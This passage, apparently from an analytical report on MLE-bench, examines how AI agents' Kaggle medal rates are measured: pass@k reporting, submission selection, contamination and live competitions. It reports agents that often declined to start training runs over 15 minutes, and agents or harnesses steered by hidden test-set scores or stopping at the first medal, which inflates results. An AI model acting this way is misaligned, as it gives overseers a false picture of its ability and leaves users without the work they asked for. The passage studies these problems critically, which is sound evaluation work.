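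Kaggle's rule for humans is slightly more generous than MLE-bench's rule for agents, though. MLE-bench grades one file per run, while Kaggle usually counts the better of two submissions that a team selects. An agent that could nominate two scripts from each run would earn a somewhat higher medal rate within Kaggle's rules.

Repeated attempts also give an agent more chances to win a medal by luck. In the brain-tumour contest, submitting eight independent sets of random guesses instead of one would raise the chance of a gold from 2–9% to 15–53%. Few of the 75 competitions are that noisy, but pass@k counts a medal in any competition where at least one of the k runs wins one by luck.

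The comparison between more attempts and more time has the same flaw. Four 24-hour runs take GPT-4o about as long as its 100-hour run, which had a medal rate of 11.8%. Its pass@4 must be at least 13.7%, since the rate reaches 17.0% at six attempts and each further attempt adds no more than the one before. This doesn't show that several fresh starts are better than one long run, because pass@4 assumes that someone who knows the test answers picks the best of the four submissions, while AIDE had to choose its own submission in the 100-hour run.

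Pass@k is a legitimate measure for a company that has an agent train a model for its own products. The company can collect fresh data, test all eight results and keep the best one, so it needs only one attempt to succeed. Its relevant success rate is closer to 34% than to 17%, but that rate doesn't measure where the agent would have placed on Kaggle.

### How OpenAI's system cards report MLE-bench

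OpenAI has reported MLE-bench results in several of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but not always as the medal rate per run. The *o1 System Card* (2024) covers all 75 competitions and defines the outcome as "bronze pass@1 or pass@n", the share of competitions in which a model wins at least a bronze medal given one attempt or several. It highlights the result for ten attempts, where o1-preview won a medal in 37% of competitions.

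The number of attempts (k) affected how the models compared. With ten attempts, o1-preview led the finished version of o1 by 13 points, with o1 scoring about 24%. With fewer attempts, including just one, the two performed about the same. One possible explanation is that o1-preview's results varied more between runs, so it won a medal at least once in more competitions.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI gives good reasons for its choice of k. It reports pass@128 on coding problems from its job interviews because the questions include the tests that the code must pass, so a model can check all 128 answers and submit one that works. It reports pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, because a real engineer has to write the fix without seeing the tests used to grade it.

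A Kaggle entrant is in the same position as that engineer, because the private test data stay hidden until the competition closes. By OpenAI's own reasoning, pass@1 is the right main result to report for MLE-bench, and the ten-attempt result shows only what the model can reach with outside help choosing among its attempts.

The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a later coding model, uses a smaller set of competitions. OpenAI describes it as 30 of the "most interesting and diverse" competitions among those with under 50 GB of data and a ten-hour limit. The outcome is defined as in the o1 card, again with both pass@1 and pass@n. OpenAI presents the results in charts and states that the model did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and better than GPT-5-Thinking.

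In that card, too, OpenAI explains its choice of k for other tests. For one benchmark of software vulnerabilities, it reports pass@1 over three attempts to measure how consistently a model finds them. For hacking puzzles it reports pass@12, which is reasonable because a solver who finds the hidden string knows the puzzle is solved. OpenAI gives no such explanation for MLE-bench.

The smaller set also has a different mix of difficulty. According to Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, who tested an agent of their own on the same 30 competitions, it has five Low, 20 Medium and five High. Low competitions make up 17% of this set and 29% of the full one. If o1-preview did as well on these competitions as on others of the same level, its medal rate on the 30 would be:

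(5 × 34.3% + 20 × 8.8% + 5 × 10.0%) / 30 ≈ 13%

The same agent's medal rate would therefore fall three or four percentage points on the smaller set of competitions, and rise about twenty with ten attempts instead of one. A medal rate from a system card can be compared with the 16.9% only if the reader knows the number of attempts and the set of competitions.

Both cards use the original paper's standard of a bronze medal or better. The public results table is stricter about attempts than the cards, because OpenAI asks developers to report the mean of at least three runs with its standard error. For several entries with incomplete runs, the published average counts each missing attempt as a failure, which can only lower the rate.

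### Choosing among hundreds of scripts

Even in a single run, AIDE makes many attempts, since it writes several scripts and submits only one. It chooses by validation score, which each script calculates by estimating its own accuracy on training data it set aside. If that estimate is unreliable, AIDE can miss a medal.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how many medals agents lose this way. Working mostly at Meta, they ran AIDE and three agents of their own on the 22 Low competitions, with the open model DeepSeek-R1 writing the code. They then compared three ways of using the scores:

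| Score that guides the search | Score that picks the submission | Gain in medal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | baseline |
| Validation | Hidden test set | 9 to 13 |
| Hidden test set | Hidden test set | 9.4 to 16.6 |

Most of the loss came from choosing the final submission without test scores. Using test scores only for that choice gave two of the four agents the full gain they would have had from using them throughout. The other two, including AIDE, got more than 60% of that gain. AIDE's potential gain was the largest, at 16.6 points.

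Chan and colleagues also tracked AIDE's medal rate over the 24 hours, using both its own validation scores and the real test scores. The rate kept rising on the validation scores but levelled off and fell slightly on the test scores. This matches what they saw when AIDE replaced a good script with a worse one.

Submitting a few scripts instead of one fixes much of this. Toledo and colleagues took the three scripts with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test set, which raised the medal rate by about 10 points. The two submissions Kaggle usually lets entrants nominate would presumably recover part of that. If better selection had raised o1-preview's medal rate on the Low competitions by 10 points, it would have won about 2.2 more medals per run, and its overall rate would have been close to 20%. This is a rough guess, since Toledo and colleagues used a different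 model and hardware and didn't test the other 53 competitions.

Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting, meaning that the agent adjusts its scripts to the quirks of the validation data until the scores stop reflecting real accuracy. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later argued that most of the loss was noise instead. Each script used its own method to split the data and calculate its score, so a script could rank first because of a lucky split or a bug that reported a perfect score.

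To test this, they took the scoring away from the agent. Their system, AIRA2, splits the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for picking the final submission. The agent never sees the answers in the last two parts, and a separate program does the scoring. On the 30-competition set, with three runs on eight GPUs, the results were:

| AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 Pro | Medal rate, 24 hours (%) | Medal rate, 72 hours (%) | Mean percentile, 24 hours | Mean percentile, 72 hours |
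|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts score themselves | 46.5 | 47.5 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate, fixed scoring | 57.8 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The medal rates have standard errors of about five points, so the 11-point difference at 24 hours could be partly chance. The percentile scores, with errors of about four points, give a clearer result. The agent kept improving over another two days of searching with fixed scoring, but not with self-scoring.

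If the agent had been overfitting, its choices should have got worse when the researchers picked the final submission with the same 10% of data that had guided the search, but this made almost no difference. The remaining gap to a perfect choice was about four percentile points. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 9 to 13, which counts medals on easier competitions, but the experiment is good evidence that unreliable scoring caused much of the loss.

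*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar gap between the submission an agent picks and the best one it made. The gap was a particular problem for strategies whose attempts share little information. Independent one-shot attempts produced the best top submissions, and strict instructions about validation helped the agent choose slightly better but made its best submission worse. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods used, not with the number of submissions. If so, choosing among eight separate runs of o1-preview would be especially hard, because each run uses its own validation methods.

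AIRA2's scoring program gives the agent roughly the same feedback that the public leaderboard gives people. It scores all candidates on the same data, with the answers hidden, and the final result comes from different data. OpenAI's 2024 agents had no such feedback. This may have hurt their results more than the molecule contest suggests, because plentiful training data in that contest made it easy for careful entrants to estimate their own scores.

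### Steering by the hidden test set

With test-set feedback, the agent, or the program around it, also receives a submission's score on the data that decide the medal. It can use the scores to choose which scripts to improve, or stop as soon as one wins a medal.

Stopping at the first medal turns a single run into a pass@k measurement, where k is the number of scripts graded. Suppose an agent writes 20 scripts, each with an independent 3% chance of a medal. If it submits one at random, its medal rate is 3%. If it grades them one by one and stops at the first medal, the rate is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Real scripts from one run resemble each other, so the actual effect is smaller. The experiment by Toledo and colleagues provides a better estimate, with gains of 9 to 17 points on the Low competitions for the agents of 2025.

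None of this affects the 16.9%, because o1-preview never received any test scores. The problem concerns the later results to which people compare it.

### The 2026 dispute over the results table

In February 2026, OpenAI's results table gained two entries that differed from the others in this respect: Disarray, an agent that combines models from three companies, and LoongFlow. OpenAI at first listed both among the other entries and marked them for known leakage. The maintainers later moved them to a separate table of additional submissions.

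A developer then objected in a long post on the benchmark's GitHub page. The critic had gone through the published code and papers for the entries and alleged that at least two other agents, still in the main table, also used test-set results. These are the critic's descriptions of the four agents, with what the critic reports of the developers' own statements:

| Agent | Medal rates (%) | Table | The critic's account | The developers' position |
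|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.78 | Separate | Used test-set feedback in some form, with no public code to check | Reported the feedback themselves |
| LoongFlow | 62.66 | Separate | Test scores guided which scripts the agent developed and when it stopped | Published their code |
| Famou-Agent | 43.56, 59.56 and 64.44 | Main | Public code ranks candidates by test score, with a bonus for each medal | Said that feedback came only from a separate validation set |
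| Leeroo's KAPSO | 50.67 | Main | The run ends when a submission wins a medal | Described this rule openly in their paper |

If the critic quotes the paper correctly, Leeroo's developers described the stopping rule, so the dispute is mostly about whether an agent that uses it belongs in the main table.

The allegation against Famou-Agent is more serious and harder to settle. According to the critic, the code adds one point to a candidate's score for a bronze medal on the test set, two for silver and three for gold, and the repository never contained an alternative that used validation data. The critic also reports that the team emptied the repository on 15 March 2026, after others had raised concerns about test-set feedback, though earlier copies survive. But the code is an example for one competition, the one on insulting comments. It shows that someone wrote a version of the agent that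 learns from test scores, but it doesn't establish that the team used that version for its submitted runs. The team's statement contradicts the claim that it did.

The critic's broader complaint was that OpenAI's enforcement discouraged disclosure. By the critic's count, only 15 of the 28 entries in the main table came with complete code, eight had partial material and five had none. Developers who disclosed their methods could lose their place, while OpenAI presumed that those who disclosed nothing had followed the rules. The critic proposed returning to one table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. The criticism of the enforcement seems fair, and the columns would help readers with either one table or two.

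The critic is less convincing in arguing that, without controlled experiments, nobody can claim that test-set feedback matters more than other differences, such as faster hardware or access to published solutions. Toledo and colleagues had already run a controlled experiment on feedback and found a large effect. The table is a poor guide to the size of that effect. In the copy with both marked entries, Disarray led the best unmarked entry by 16 points and LoongFlow led it by just over one, and the agents also used different language models.

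Choosing by the test score also differs from using a faster GPU because it raises the medal rate even if none of the models improve. A faster GPU can help an agent train a better model, which will then do better on new data too. Kaggle's human entrants could use whatever hardware they owned or rented, but none of them could see a private score before the competition closed, so a medal rate that depends on such scores has no counterpart on the human leaderboards.

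## Did the models already know the solutions?

Most of the 75 competitions closed years before OpenAI tested its agents, and the winners often published their solutions. Language models are trained on text from the web, so o1-preview's training data may have included some of these solutions. Chan and colleagues looked for signs that this had inflated the agents' scores and found none. But their two main experiments used GPT-4o rather than o1-preview, and were not sensitive enough to detect a moderate effect.

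This problem is usually called contamination. Chan and colleagues follow Dekoninck and colleagues in using the word for artificially high scores that don't carry over to new problems. In this sense, a model is contaminated if it does well in a competition only because it has seen the solution. A model that learned from Kaggle's forums how to combine several image models isn't contaminated if it can do the same on an unfamiliar problem.

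A model could have met the answers to the test data, the code of a good solution, or just the idea behind it. OpenAI handled these differently:

| What the model may have met | OpenAI's safeguard or test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers | A rule that a trained model must produce the predictions, and a check of logs and code | Answers that influence a script in less obvious ways |
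| Winning code | A comparison with 50 notebooks per competition | Rewritten code, and code published elsewhere |
| Winning ideas | No safeguard, but two experiments with GPT-4o | Moderate effects, and anything specific to o1-preview |

### Test answers

Memorised answers are a bigger risk on MLE-bench than on Kaggle, because the answers to all 75 of OpenAI's test sets were public. Chan and colleagues accept that models may have trained on "even the datasets including our test set".

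Language models can memorise data files. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model (the version before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions) the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset, a beginners' exercise in predicting which passengers survived. It reproduced several of the following rows. In a more systematic test, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 Titanic rows correctly and the older GPT-3.5 completed 194. Neither model completed any rows correctly on Spaceship Titanic, a newer Kaggle exercise with invented passengers.

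A follow-up with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), counts a row as correct only if every character matches. It found the same sharp divide, with models completing almost no rows of some datasets and over 90% of others. A result for one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another, so OpenAI would have needed to run such a test on each competition's data to rule out memorisation.

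But o1-preview probably won few medals this way. OpenAI avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle, so Titanic isn't among the 75 competitions. In image and sound competitions, a model would usually have to remember which answer belongs to which file name, and the names are often meaningless.

OpenAI used GPT-4o mini to check logs and code, and it also found no confirmed case of hand-written predictions. An agent relying on hundreds of remembered answers would have had to write them into its code, where a reviewer could see them.

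### Winning code

OpenAI used Dolos, a program that teachers use to detect plagiarism in programming exercises, to compare code with public notebooks. Dolos first converts the code into a form that omits the names of variables and functions, so renaming them doesn't hide a copy. It then breaks each file into overlapping sequences of 23 code elements and counts how many sequences two files share.

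Chan and colleagues found no medal-winning submission above their 60% threshold. This check is better evidence about the headline result than the experiments below because it includes o1-preview's submissions.

The comparison is good evidence against wholesale copying of popular notebooks, but an agent could copy a good part of a script and stay below the high threshold of 60%. Fifty notebooks can also be a small share of those available, since a single contest can have more than 900. Some winners publish their code on GitHub instead, which the comparison wouldn't cover.

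Another model may have copied some of its output. According to a footnote in the paper, Chan and colleagues tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but had to give up because Google's service kept blocking its output as "recitation", meaning text too close to existing material. However, ordinary machine-learning scripts contain many standard passages, which a filter could mistake for copying. The blocking also isn't evidence about whether o1-preview copied anything.

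### Winning ideas and the familiarity test

Reused ideas are the hardest to check for. A winner's forum post might explain that a particular network works well on spectrograms (pictures of sound) with the background noise removed. A model trained on that post can write a new script that follows the advice but shares no code with anyone's notebook, and the agent's log will look normal.

Chan and colleagues therefore measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. Earlier research had found that models give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. For a document of N tokens, they defined familiarity as the average probability that the model gives to each token when it has read everything before it:

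familiarity = (1/N) × Σ P(token i | all earlier tokens)

MLE-bench measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition's main page and its five most popular forum posts, and averaged the results. Those posts are the right ones to choose because they are usually by winners explaining their approach. The paper then plotted familiarity against GPT-4o's normalised score and found no positive relationship.

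If GPT-4o did well mainly on competitions it remembered, the plot should have shown it. A weaker effect, such as a correlation of 0.2, could easily go unnoticed, because with only 75 competitions, two unrelated quantities will often show a correlation that large in either direction.

The measure of familiarity is also rough. A model can predict a post in plain, conventional English fairly well without having seen it, but a post full of numbers and code is hard to predict even if it was in the training data. This makes it harder to tell the competitions the model knows from those it doesn't.

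A more basic problem is that the test only compares competitions with one another. If GPT-4o had been trained on the winners' posts for nearly all 75, its scores could be too high across the benchmark without any correlation between familiarity and score. Difficulty could also hide an effect, because competitions with large prizes tend to attract more discussion, which makes them more familiar to the model, but also stronger entrants, which makes gold harder to reach.

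### The rewritten descriptions

The second experiment avoids some of these problems because it compares each competition with a disguised version of itself. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any inessential text. They also added an option to hide AIDE's references to Kaggle. If GPT-4o depended on recognising a competition and recalling a solution, its medal rate should have fallen.

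It hardly changed. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% ± 1.0 of attempts with the rewritten descriptions, over ten runs, compared with 8.5% ± 0.6 with the originals. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.17 percentage points

Two standard errors are about 2.3 points, so the true effect of the rewriting could be between a gain of 2.2 points and a loss of 2.4, which would be 28% of GPT-4o's medals. The result therefore rules out that GPT-4o won most of its medals by recognising the descriptions, but it could have won a quarter of them that way. Four times as many runs on the rewritten versions would have narrowed the margin to about 1.6 points.

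The rewriting also did little to disguise the contest, at least in the one example that Chan and colleagues printed in full. The rewritten description of the molecule contest omits the names of the four universities behind it, the explanation of their research, the schedule and the prizes. But the column to predict is still called `scalar_coupling_constant`, one of the files is still `mulliken_charges.csv`, and the sample submission still starts at number 2324604. A model trained on the contest's forum could recognise it from these details.

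OpenAI presumably kept the file and column names because the agent needs them to load the data. It could have renamed them in the data as well. Even then, some datasets would be hard to disguise because few competitions have similar tasks, such as identifying whales from photographs.

### Would the result hold for o1-preview?

Neither experiment used o1-preview, whose medal rate is about twice GPT-4o's. Both models come from OpenAI and may have learned from similar data, but o1-preview might be better at turning a partly remembered idea into working code. If recognition accounted for 28% of o1-preview's medals, the most that the rewriting test allows for GPT-4o, its medal rate without that help would be about 12% instead of 16.9%. This calculation only illustrates the remaining uncertainty, and there is no evidence that the effect is that large.

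o1-preview's results are ambiguous evidence of contamination. More than half of its medals are gold, and contamination would tend to produce golds because the most popular posts describe winning solutions. But standard modern methods and crowded leaderboards would also produce a surplus of golds. o1-preview won no medal in at least 35 of the 75 competitions, despite 16 attempts at each. Solutions to Kaggle competitions are often public, so exposure to a solution was evidently not enough for o1-preview to reproduce its result.

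Other researchers have seen models overlook well-known solutions. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *MLE-STAR* that language models suggested logistic regression, a simple and very old method, for the contest on toxic comments. A model that could recall the winning solution should have suggested something much stronger. The researchers suspect that models favour methods that appear often in their training data over better recent ones.

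Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination probably had minimal effects on their results, but say that their experiments don't rule out subtler effects or guarantee anything about future models. In a 2025 presentation, they wrote that they hadn't been able to show any effect of contamination but that it was "still a worry". The conclusion that the effects were minimal seems reasonable for GPT-4o. For o1-preview, it is an assumption that the experiments make more plausible but don't test.

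### Checks on newer models

Later models could have trained on more Kaggle material, and the MLE-bench results have been public since 2024. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's log check and code comparison to medal-winning submissions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The log check flagged nothing, and no submission was more than 60% similar to a top notebook. OpenAI used the same checks in 2024, and they don't detect ideas borrowed from known solutions.

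To check whether their agent had reused ideas, Nam and colleagues paired its solutions with popular forum posts from seven competitions, 75 pairs in all, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each solution was new. In every pair, Gemini judged the solution sufficiently different from the post. This is somewhat reassuring, but a solution can depend on one remembered trick and still look new as a whole. The result would be more convincing if they had also shown that Gemini reliably identifies solutions that people had deliberately based on a post.

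Other developers assume that the models have had some exposure. *AutoMind* (2025), which presents a data-science agent, states that models have likely seen the MLE-bench competitions in training, so it adds two tasks from more recent contests. *AgentGA* (2026) states that a model may have seen task descriptions, recipes for preparing the data, complete solutions and discussions of leaks. Those discussions matter for MLE-bench because a model that had read about the leak in the pizza contest could use it without discovering it independently.

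*AgentGA* recommends reading its scores as performance given "whatever public prior knowledge the underlying models bring", and notes that two agents built on the same model share the same exposure. Contamination is therefore a smaller problem when comparing scaffolds than when comparing an agent with people. For example, memory can't easily explain why GPT-4o's medal rate was about ten times higher in the AIDE scaffold than in MLAB. OpenAI's claim compares an agent with people, so contamination could still affect it. A cleaner test is to use competitions that closed after the model's training, as several researchers have since done.

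### Agents that look up solutions

OpenAI's own agents had to work without other people's solutions, except for whatever the models retained from training. Many later agents are designed to search for outside knowledge. OpenAI asks developers to disclose whether an agent had internet access or had Kaggle solutions in its prompts, but its results table has no column for either.

KompeteAI, the agent built by Kulibaba and colleagues, searches Kaggle for similar competitions and their winning solutions, and also reads research papers. It can do this at any point in a run, for example when it runs out of ideas. Kulibaba and colleagues say they blocked access to solutions for the competition under test, including those published after it closed.

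That restriction is important but leaves a gap, because many Kaggle competitions closely resemble others, and a winning solution to one is a good starting point for another. MLE-bench includes three annual contests on identifying pressed plants, two on identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, and two on converting written text to its spoken form, one in English and one in Russian.

When Kulibaba and colleagues switched off KompeteAI's search, the average share of human entrants the agent beat on the 15 Low competitions in their own benchmark fell from 47.6% to 45.1%. With three runs per version, luck could account for much of that difference. If the gain from searching is real, its small size might mean the model already knew most of what it could find, or made poor use of what it found.

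MLE-STAR starts each run by using Google Search to find suitable models and example code, because the language model may not know how to use a recent one. It then tests what it finds and merges the best candidates into a first solution. Nam and colleagues report medals in 63.6% of attempts on the Low competitions, compared with 25.8% for the best alternative they tested. MLE-STAR also refines and combines its solutions in new ways, so not all of the gap can be attributed to the search. A web search about a famous Kaggle problem can easily turn up solutions to that problem, so the comparison with forum posts is especially relevant here.

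Some agents start with knowledge prepared in advance. A table in the *MARS* paper by Chen and colleagues lists an "expert knowledge base" for Famou-Agent, lessons from 407 Kaggle competitions for ML-Master 2.0, and "None" for MARS and its larger version, MARS+. Both versions of MARS search the web for candidate models, so "None" only means that they don't start with a prepared collection. MARS and ML-Master 2.0 both have medal rates of about 56%, so an agent evidently doesn't need such a collection to reach that level. But we can't tell how much the 407 competitions helped ML-Master 2.0, because the agents used different language models and hardware.

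Outside material can also leak test answers. Someone who uploaded a dataset or a trained model to Kaggle may have used all of the competition's training data, including the part that OpenAI later turned into a test set. An agent that downloads such a model could benefit from the test answers without seeing them, and the log check and code comparison would probably not detect it. *CoMind* (2025), which presents an agent that draws on the Kaggle community's work, restricted the agent's access to public datasets during the MLE-bench evaluation.

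### Did human entrants do the same?

The models did know the solutions, up to a point. But an agent that reads shared notebooks or studies past competitions is doing something Kaggle's medallists did too. Human entrants could copy from public notebooks during a competition, and experienced ones brought lessons from earlier contests.

Human entrants could read only what others had published before the deadline. Teams competing for a prize have little reason to share their best ideas during a contest, so winners usually explain their solutions afterwards. A model developed years later may have been trained on those explanations, and an agent with web access can look them up. To give an agent the same help that people had, a developer would need to restrict it to notebooks and posts from before the deadline and use a language model whose training data also ended by then. Otherwise, an agent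 in the 2020 pressed-plants contest can use what the winners of the 2021 and 2022 contests learned.

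## How do agents fare in recent or live competitions, and against people given the same time?

*CoMind* gave its agent roughly the shared material that human entrants had. It collected 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks from MLE-bench's 75 competitions, kept only what people had posted before each deadline, and let the agent read them. With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, the agent won medals in 36% of the competitions. But the model could still have learned the winners' solutions in training.

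Three other designs avoid more of the problems with archived leaderboards. Researchers can use competitions that closed after the model was trained, enter competitions while they are running, or give people the same task, time and machine as the agent.

### Eleven recent competitions

Kulibaba and colleagues, who resubmitted agents' work on old competitions to Kaggle, also added 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025 to their benchmark, Kompete-bench. Seven involve text, such as scoring essays or finding personal data in educational documents. The other four involve sensor readings, polymers, survival after a transplant and game-playing programs. The competitions had 833 to 3,327 teams each, so a medal required finishing in roughly the top 10–12%.

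Kaggle scored the submissions on its own test data, which avoids the problem of rebuilt test sets. Each agent had three six-hour attempts. ML-Master used DeepSeek-R1, and the others used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

None of the agents won a medal, so Kulibaba and colleagues reported the percentage of human entrants each agent beat, counting an attempt without a valid submission as zero. The last column gives the number of recent competitions in which the agent produced at least one valid submission.

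| Agent | Humans beaten, 15 older competitions (%) | Humans beaten, 11 recent competitions (%) | Recent competitions with a valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6 | 14.0 | 7 |
| ML-Master | 41.2 | 10.4 | 8 |
| MLE-STAR | 37.3 | 7.6 | 7 |
| R&D-Agent | 35.0 | 6.9 | 6 |
| AIDE | 32.5 | 3.1 | 2 |

Winning no medals in 11 competitions is weak evidence by itself. Outside the Low group, o1-preview won medals in about 9% of its attempts on MLE-bench, and an agent with that rate would have a 35% chance of winning none in 11 attempts. The percentage of humans each agent beat is more informative. The best result in any one competition was KompeteAI's, which beat 38% of the humans in the personal data competition, so no agent's average reached the median.

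Invalid submissions explain part of this. In three competitions, none of the five agents produced a valid submission in any attempt. Even in the seven competitions where KompeteAI produced a valid submission, it beat only 22% of entrants on average.

### Weak models, short runs or harder problems?

The agents used the same models and time limit on the older competitions, where they beat three to ten times as many people. A weak model and a short run therefore can't explain the whole drop, although both may matter more on hard problems. KompeteAI stopped any script after 30 minutes, which leaves little time to train a large language model for a text competition. *CoMind* reports this problem in a smaller experiment, where attempts to fine-tune large models often didn't finish within a one-hour limit.

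The older competitions were also easier. Kulibaba and colleagues describe them as mostly straightforward, and say entrants in the recent ones had almost the same tools as the agents. Exposure to published solutions may also have helped the agents on the older set. It could even have helped on some of the recent ones, because those that closed in 2024 closed before either model was released. The recent competitions therefore don't all meet the condition of closing after the model's training.

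Agents can do well under Kaggle's own scoring. *AgentGA* reports that its agent beat an average of 71% of human entrants on Kaggle's official leaderboards for 16 competitions. AIDE with the same model beat 58%, as did AutoGluon, a program that builds predictive models without a language model. Earlier published results for AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo averaged 51% on these competitions, which suggests that Weco AI's claim to beat more than half of human competitors referred to an average percentile.

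Nobody has published results for o1-preview on the 11 recent competitions, but DrivenData, which runs its own data-science competitions, has tested newer models with more time. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex 24 hours on each of three DrivenData competitions. He told them to continue when they stopped, but gave no technical advice. The last column applies Kaggle's medal rule to the submission each agent chose.

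| Competition | Teams | Claude's rank | Codex's rank | Equivalent medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos (practice) | 573 | 51st | 20th | Bronze for Claude, silver for Codex |
| Who got flu vaccines (practice) | 2,277 | 251st | 297th | None |
| Children's literacy recordings (prize) | 37 | 33rd | 19th | None |

The literacy competition is the only recent prize competition of the three, and the agents did worst there. Each agent has only one result, so this could be bad luck. Still, it doesn't suggest that better models and a full day would have closed the gap on Kompete-bench.

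The agents also used their time poorly. Clark found that they often refused to start training runs longer than 15 minutes, while top human entrants sometimes train models for days. When he got Codex to work on the literacy competition for nine days, it ranked 7th, up from 12th in the 24-hour run. But 12th was the rank of its best submission in that run, and the one it chose came 19th. Both the 7th and 12th places therefore seem to come from submissions picked with knowledge of the leaderboard.

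Running agents on recent competitions costs little more than running MLE-bench, but each model with later training data has to be tested on newer competitions, and few close in any one year. The agents are also still compared with an archived human leaderboard, which includes casual entries and results from people who had shared notebooks and months to work.

### CoMind's eight live entries

A competition that is still running has no published winning solutions, so an agent can't have learned them. The developers of *CoMind* entered eight such competitions and submitted the agent's files directly to Kaggle. They report these ranks, to which the last column applies Kaggle's usual cut-offs:

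| Competition | Rank | Teams | Medal band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |

All eight ranks fall in a medal band, whereas the same agent reached one in 36% of competitions on MLE-bench. The developers describe the ranks as live positions in ongoing competitions, so they don't establish a 100% medal rate. Other teams could still overtake the agent, the final order on the private leaderboard could differ, and the Playground competition wouldn't normally award medals.

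Public notebooks probably explain much of the agent's success. The agent started from the best code that other entrants had shared. It beat the best public notebook in five of the eight competitions, but in the other three it did no better than that notebook, which anyone could have copied. OpenAI's 2024 agents didn't start from shared code, so their medal rate can't be compared directly with these ranks.

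Shared code didn't help every agent. In a separate experiment on 20 of MLE-bench's Low competitions, *CoMind* gave AIDE a popular public notebook for each new draft, and the share of human entrants AIDE beat fell from 51% to 47%.

### How much did people help?

Other live results come from people working with agents. In NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, the winner of the March 2026 Playground competition describes using three language models to write over 600,000 lines of code and run 850 experiments. The final entry combined 150 models. The winner guided the work throughout, following a method that Kaggle Grandmasters had developed, so the result reflects an expert working with agents. NVIDIA, which published the account on its blog, sells the processors used to train such models.

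Lukyanenko reports in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* that his team finished 93rd of more than 6,000 in a three-month competition on the geology of oil and gas wells. Agents wrote nearly all of his code, but he decided what to try next. Both accounts come from the entrants themselves, although anyone can check the ranks on Kaggle's public leaderboards.

Entries described as autonomous can still involve people. *Competing with AI Scientists* describes a winning solution in the first phase of a cosmology competition at the NeurIPS conference. The paper's title includes the phrase "fully agent-driven", but its abstract describes a workflow with a human in the loop.

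*CompoundingKernel* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of what the agents and people each did. Its agents competed to write fast programs for graphics processors, which is a different task from building predictive models. People didn't take part in the search, and the agents never saw official scores or ranks. But people approved each submission, added some design notes to the agents' prompts, and used the public standings to shift computing power towards problems where the entry was close behind first place.

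Weco, the company that built AIDE, makes a more ambitious claim about its agent Aiden, which competed in OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge. Entrants had to train the best language model they could within tight limits on size and computing. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026), based on a talk by AIDE co-author Zhengyao Jiang, reports roughly 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Seven of the 47 entries accepted as records were Aiden's. Conference slides published by AI Engineer (2026) list three records for the most successful human and about 1,300 experiments run by Aiden in 22 days.

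The organiser reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each had set a record at the time, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. But the number of records isn't a final rank, because an entrant who publishes seven small improvements gets more records than one who makes a single large improvement. The contributors on the slide also have fewer than 30 records between them, not 47, though the two figures may cover different periods.

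A live competition can take months, and an agent gets only one final result from it, so there is no equivalent of OpenAI's 16 runs. Entrants also choose which competitions to enter and which results to publish. Few people write about poor results, so we can't calculate a medal rate from these successes without knowing how many attempts failed.

On 2026 leaderboards, agents are increasingly ranked against people who also use agents. OpenAI says that Parameter Golf participants widely used AI coding agents, which made it harder to attribute and score their work. Older leaderboards better reflect what people could do unaided, but models are also most likely to have seen solutions to those competitions.

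### People with the same clock

Short live contests can give people and agents equal time. In the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, according to Sakana AI, about 1,000 programmers spend four hours to two weeks on an optimisation problem, such as planning deliveries. An OpenAI agent came second in a 2025 world championship for top players, which is a strong result, but the contest tests optimisation rather than machine learning.

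The first well-known comparison of AI agents with people given the same time on machine-learning tasks was RE-Bench, published in November 2024 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Wijk, Lin and colleagues recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research-engineering tasks. The agents worked on the same tasks, and included o1-preview running in AIDE, the combination that won medals in 16.9% of competitions in OpenAI's test.

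The agents could write and test ideas much faster than the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The 32-hour result takes the best of several shorter attempts, as pass@k does, rather than the score of one person working for 32 hours. The starting code scores zero and a strong reference solution scores one, so "four times" depends on how good the starting code was. Newer models have probably changed the point at which people overtake agents.

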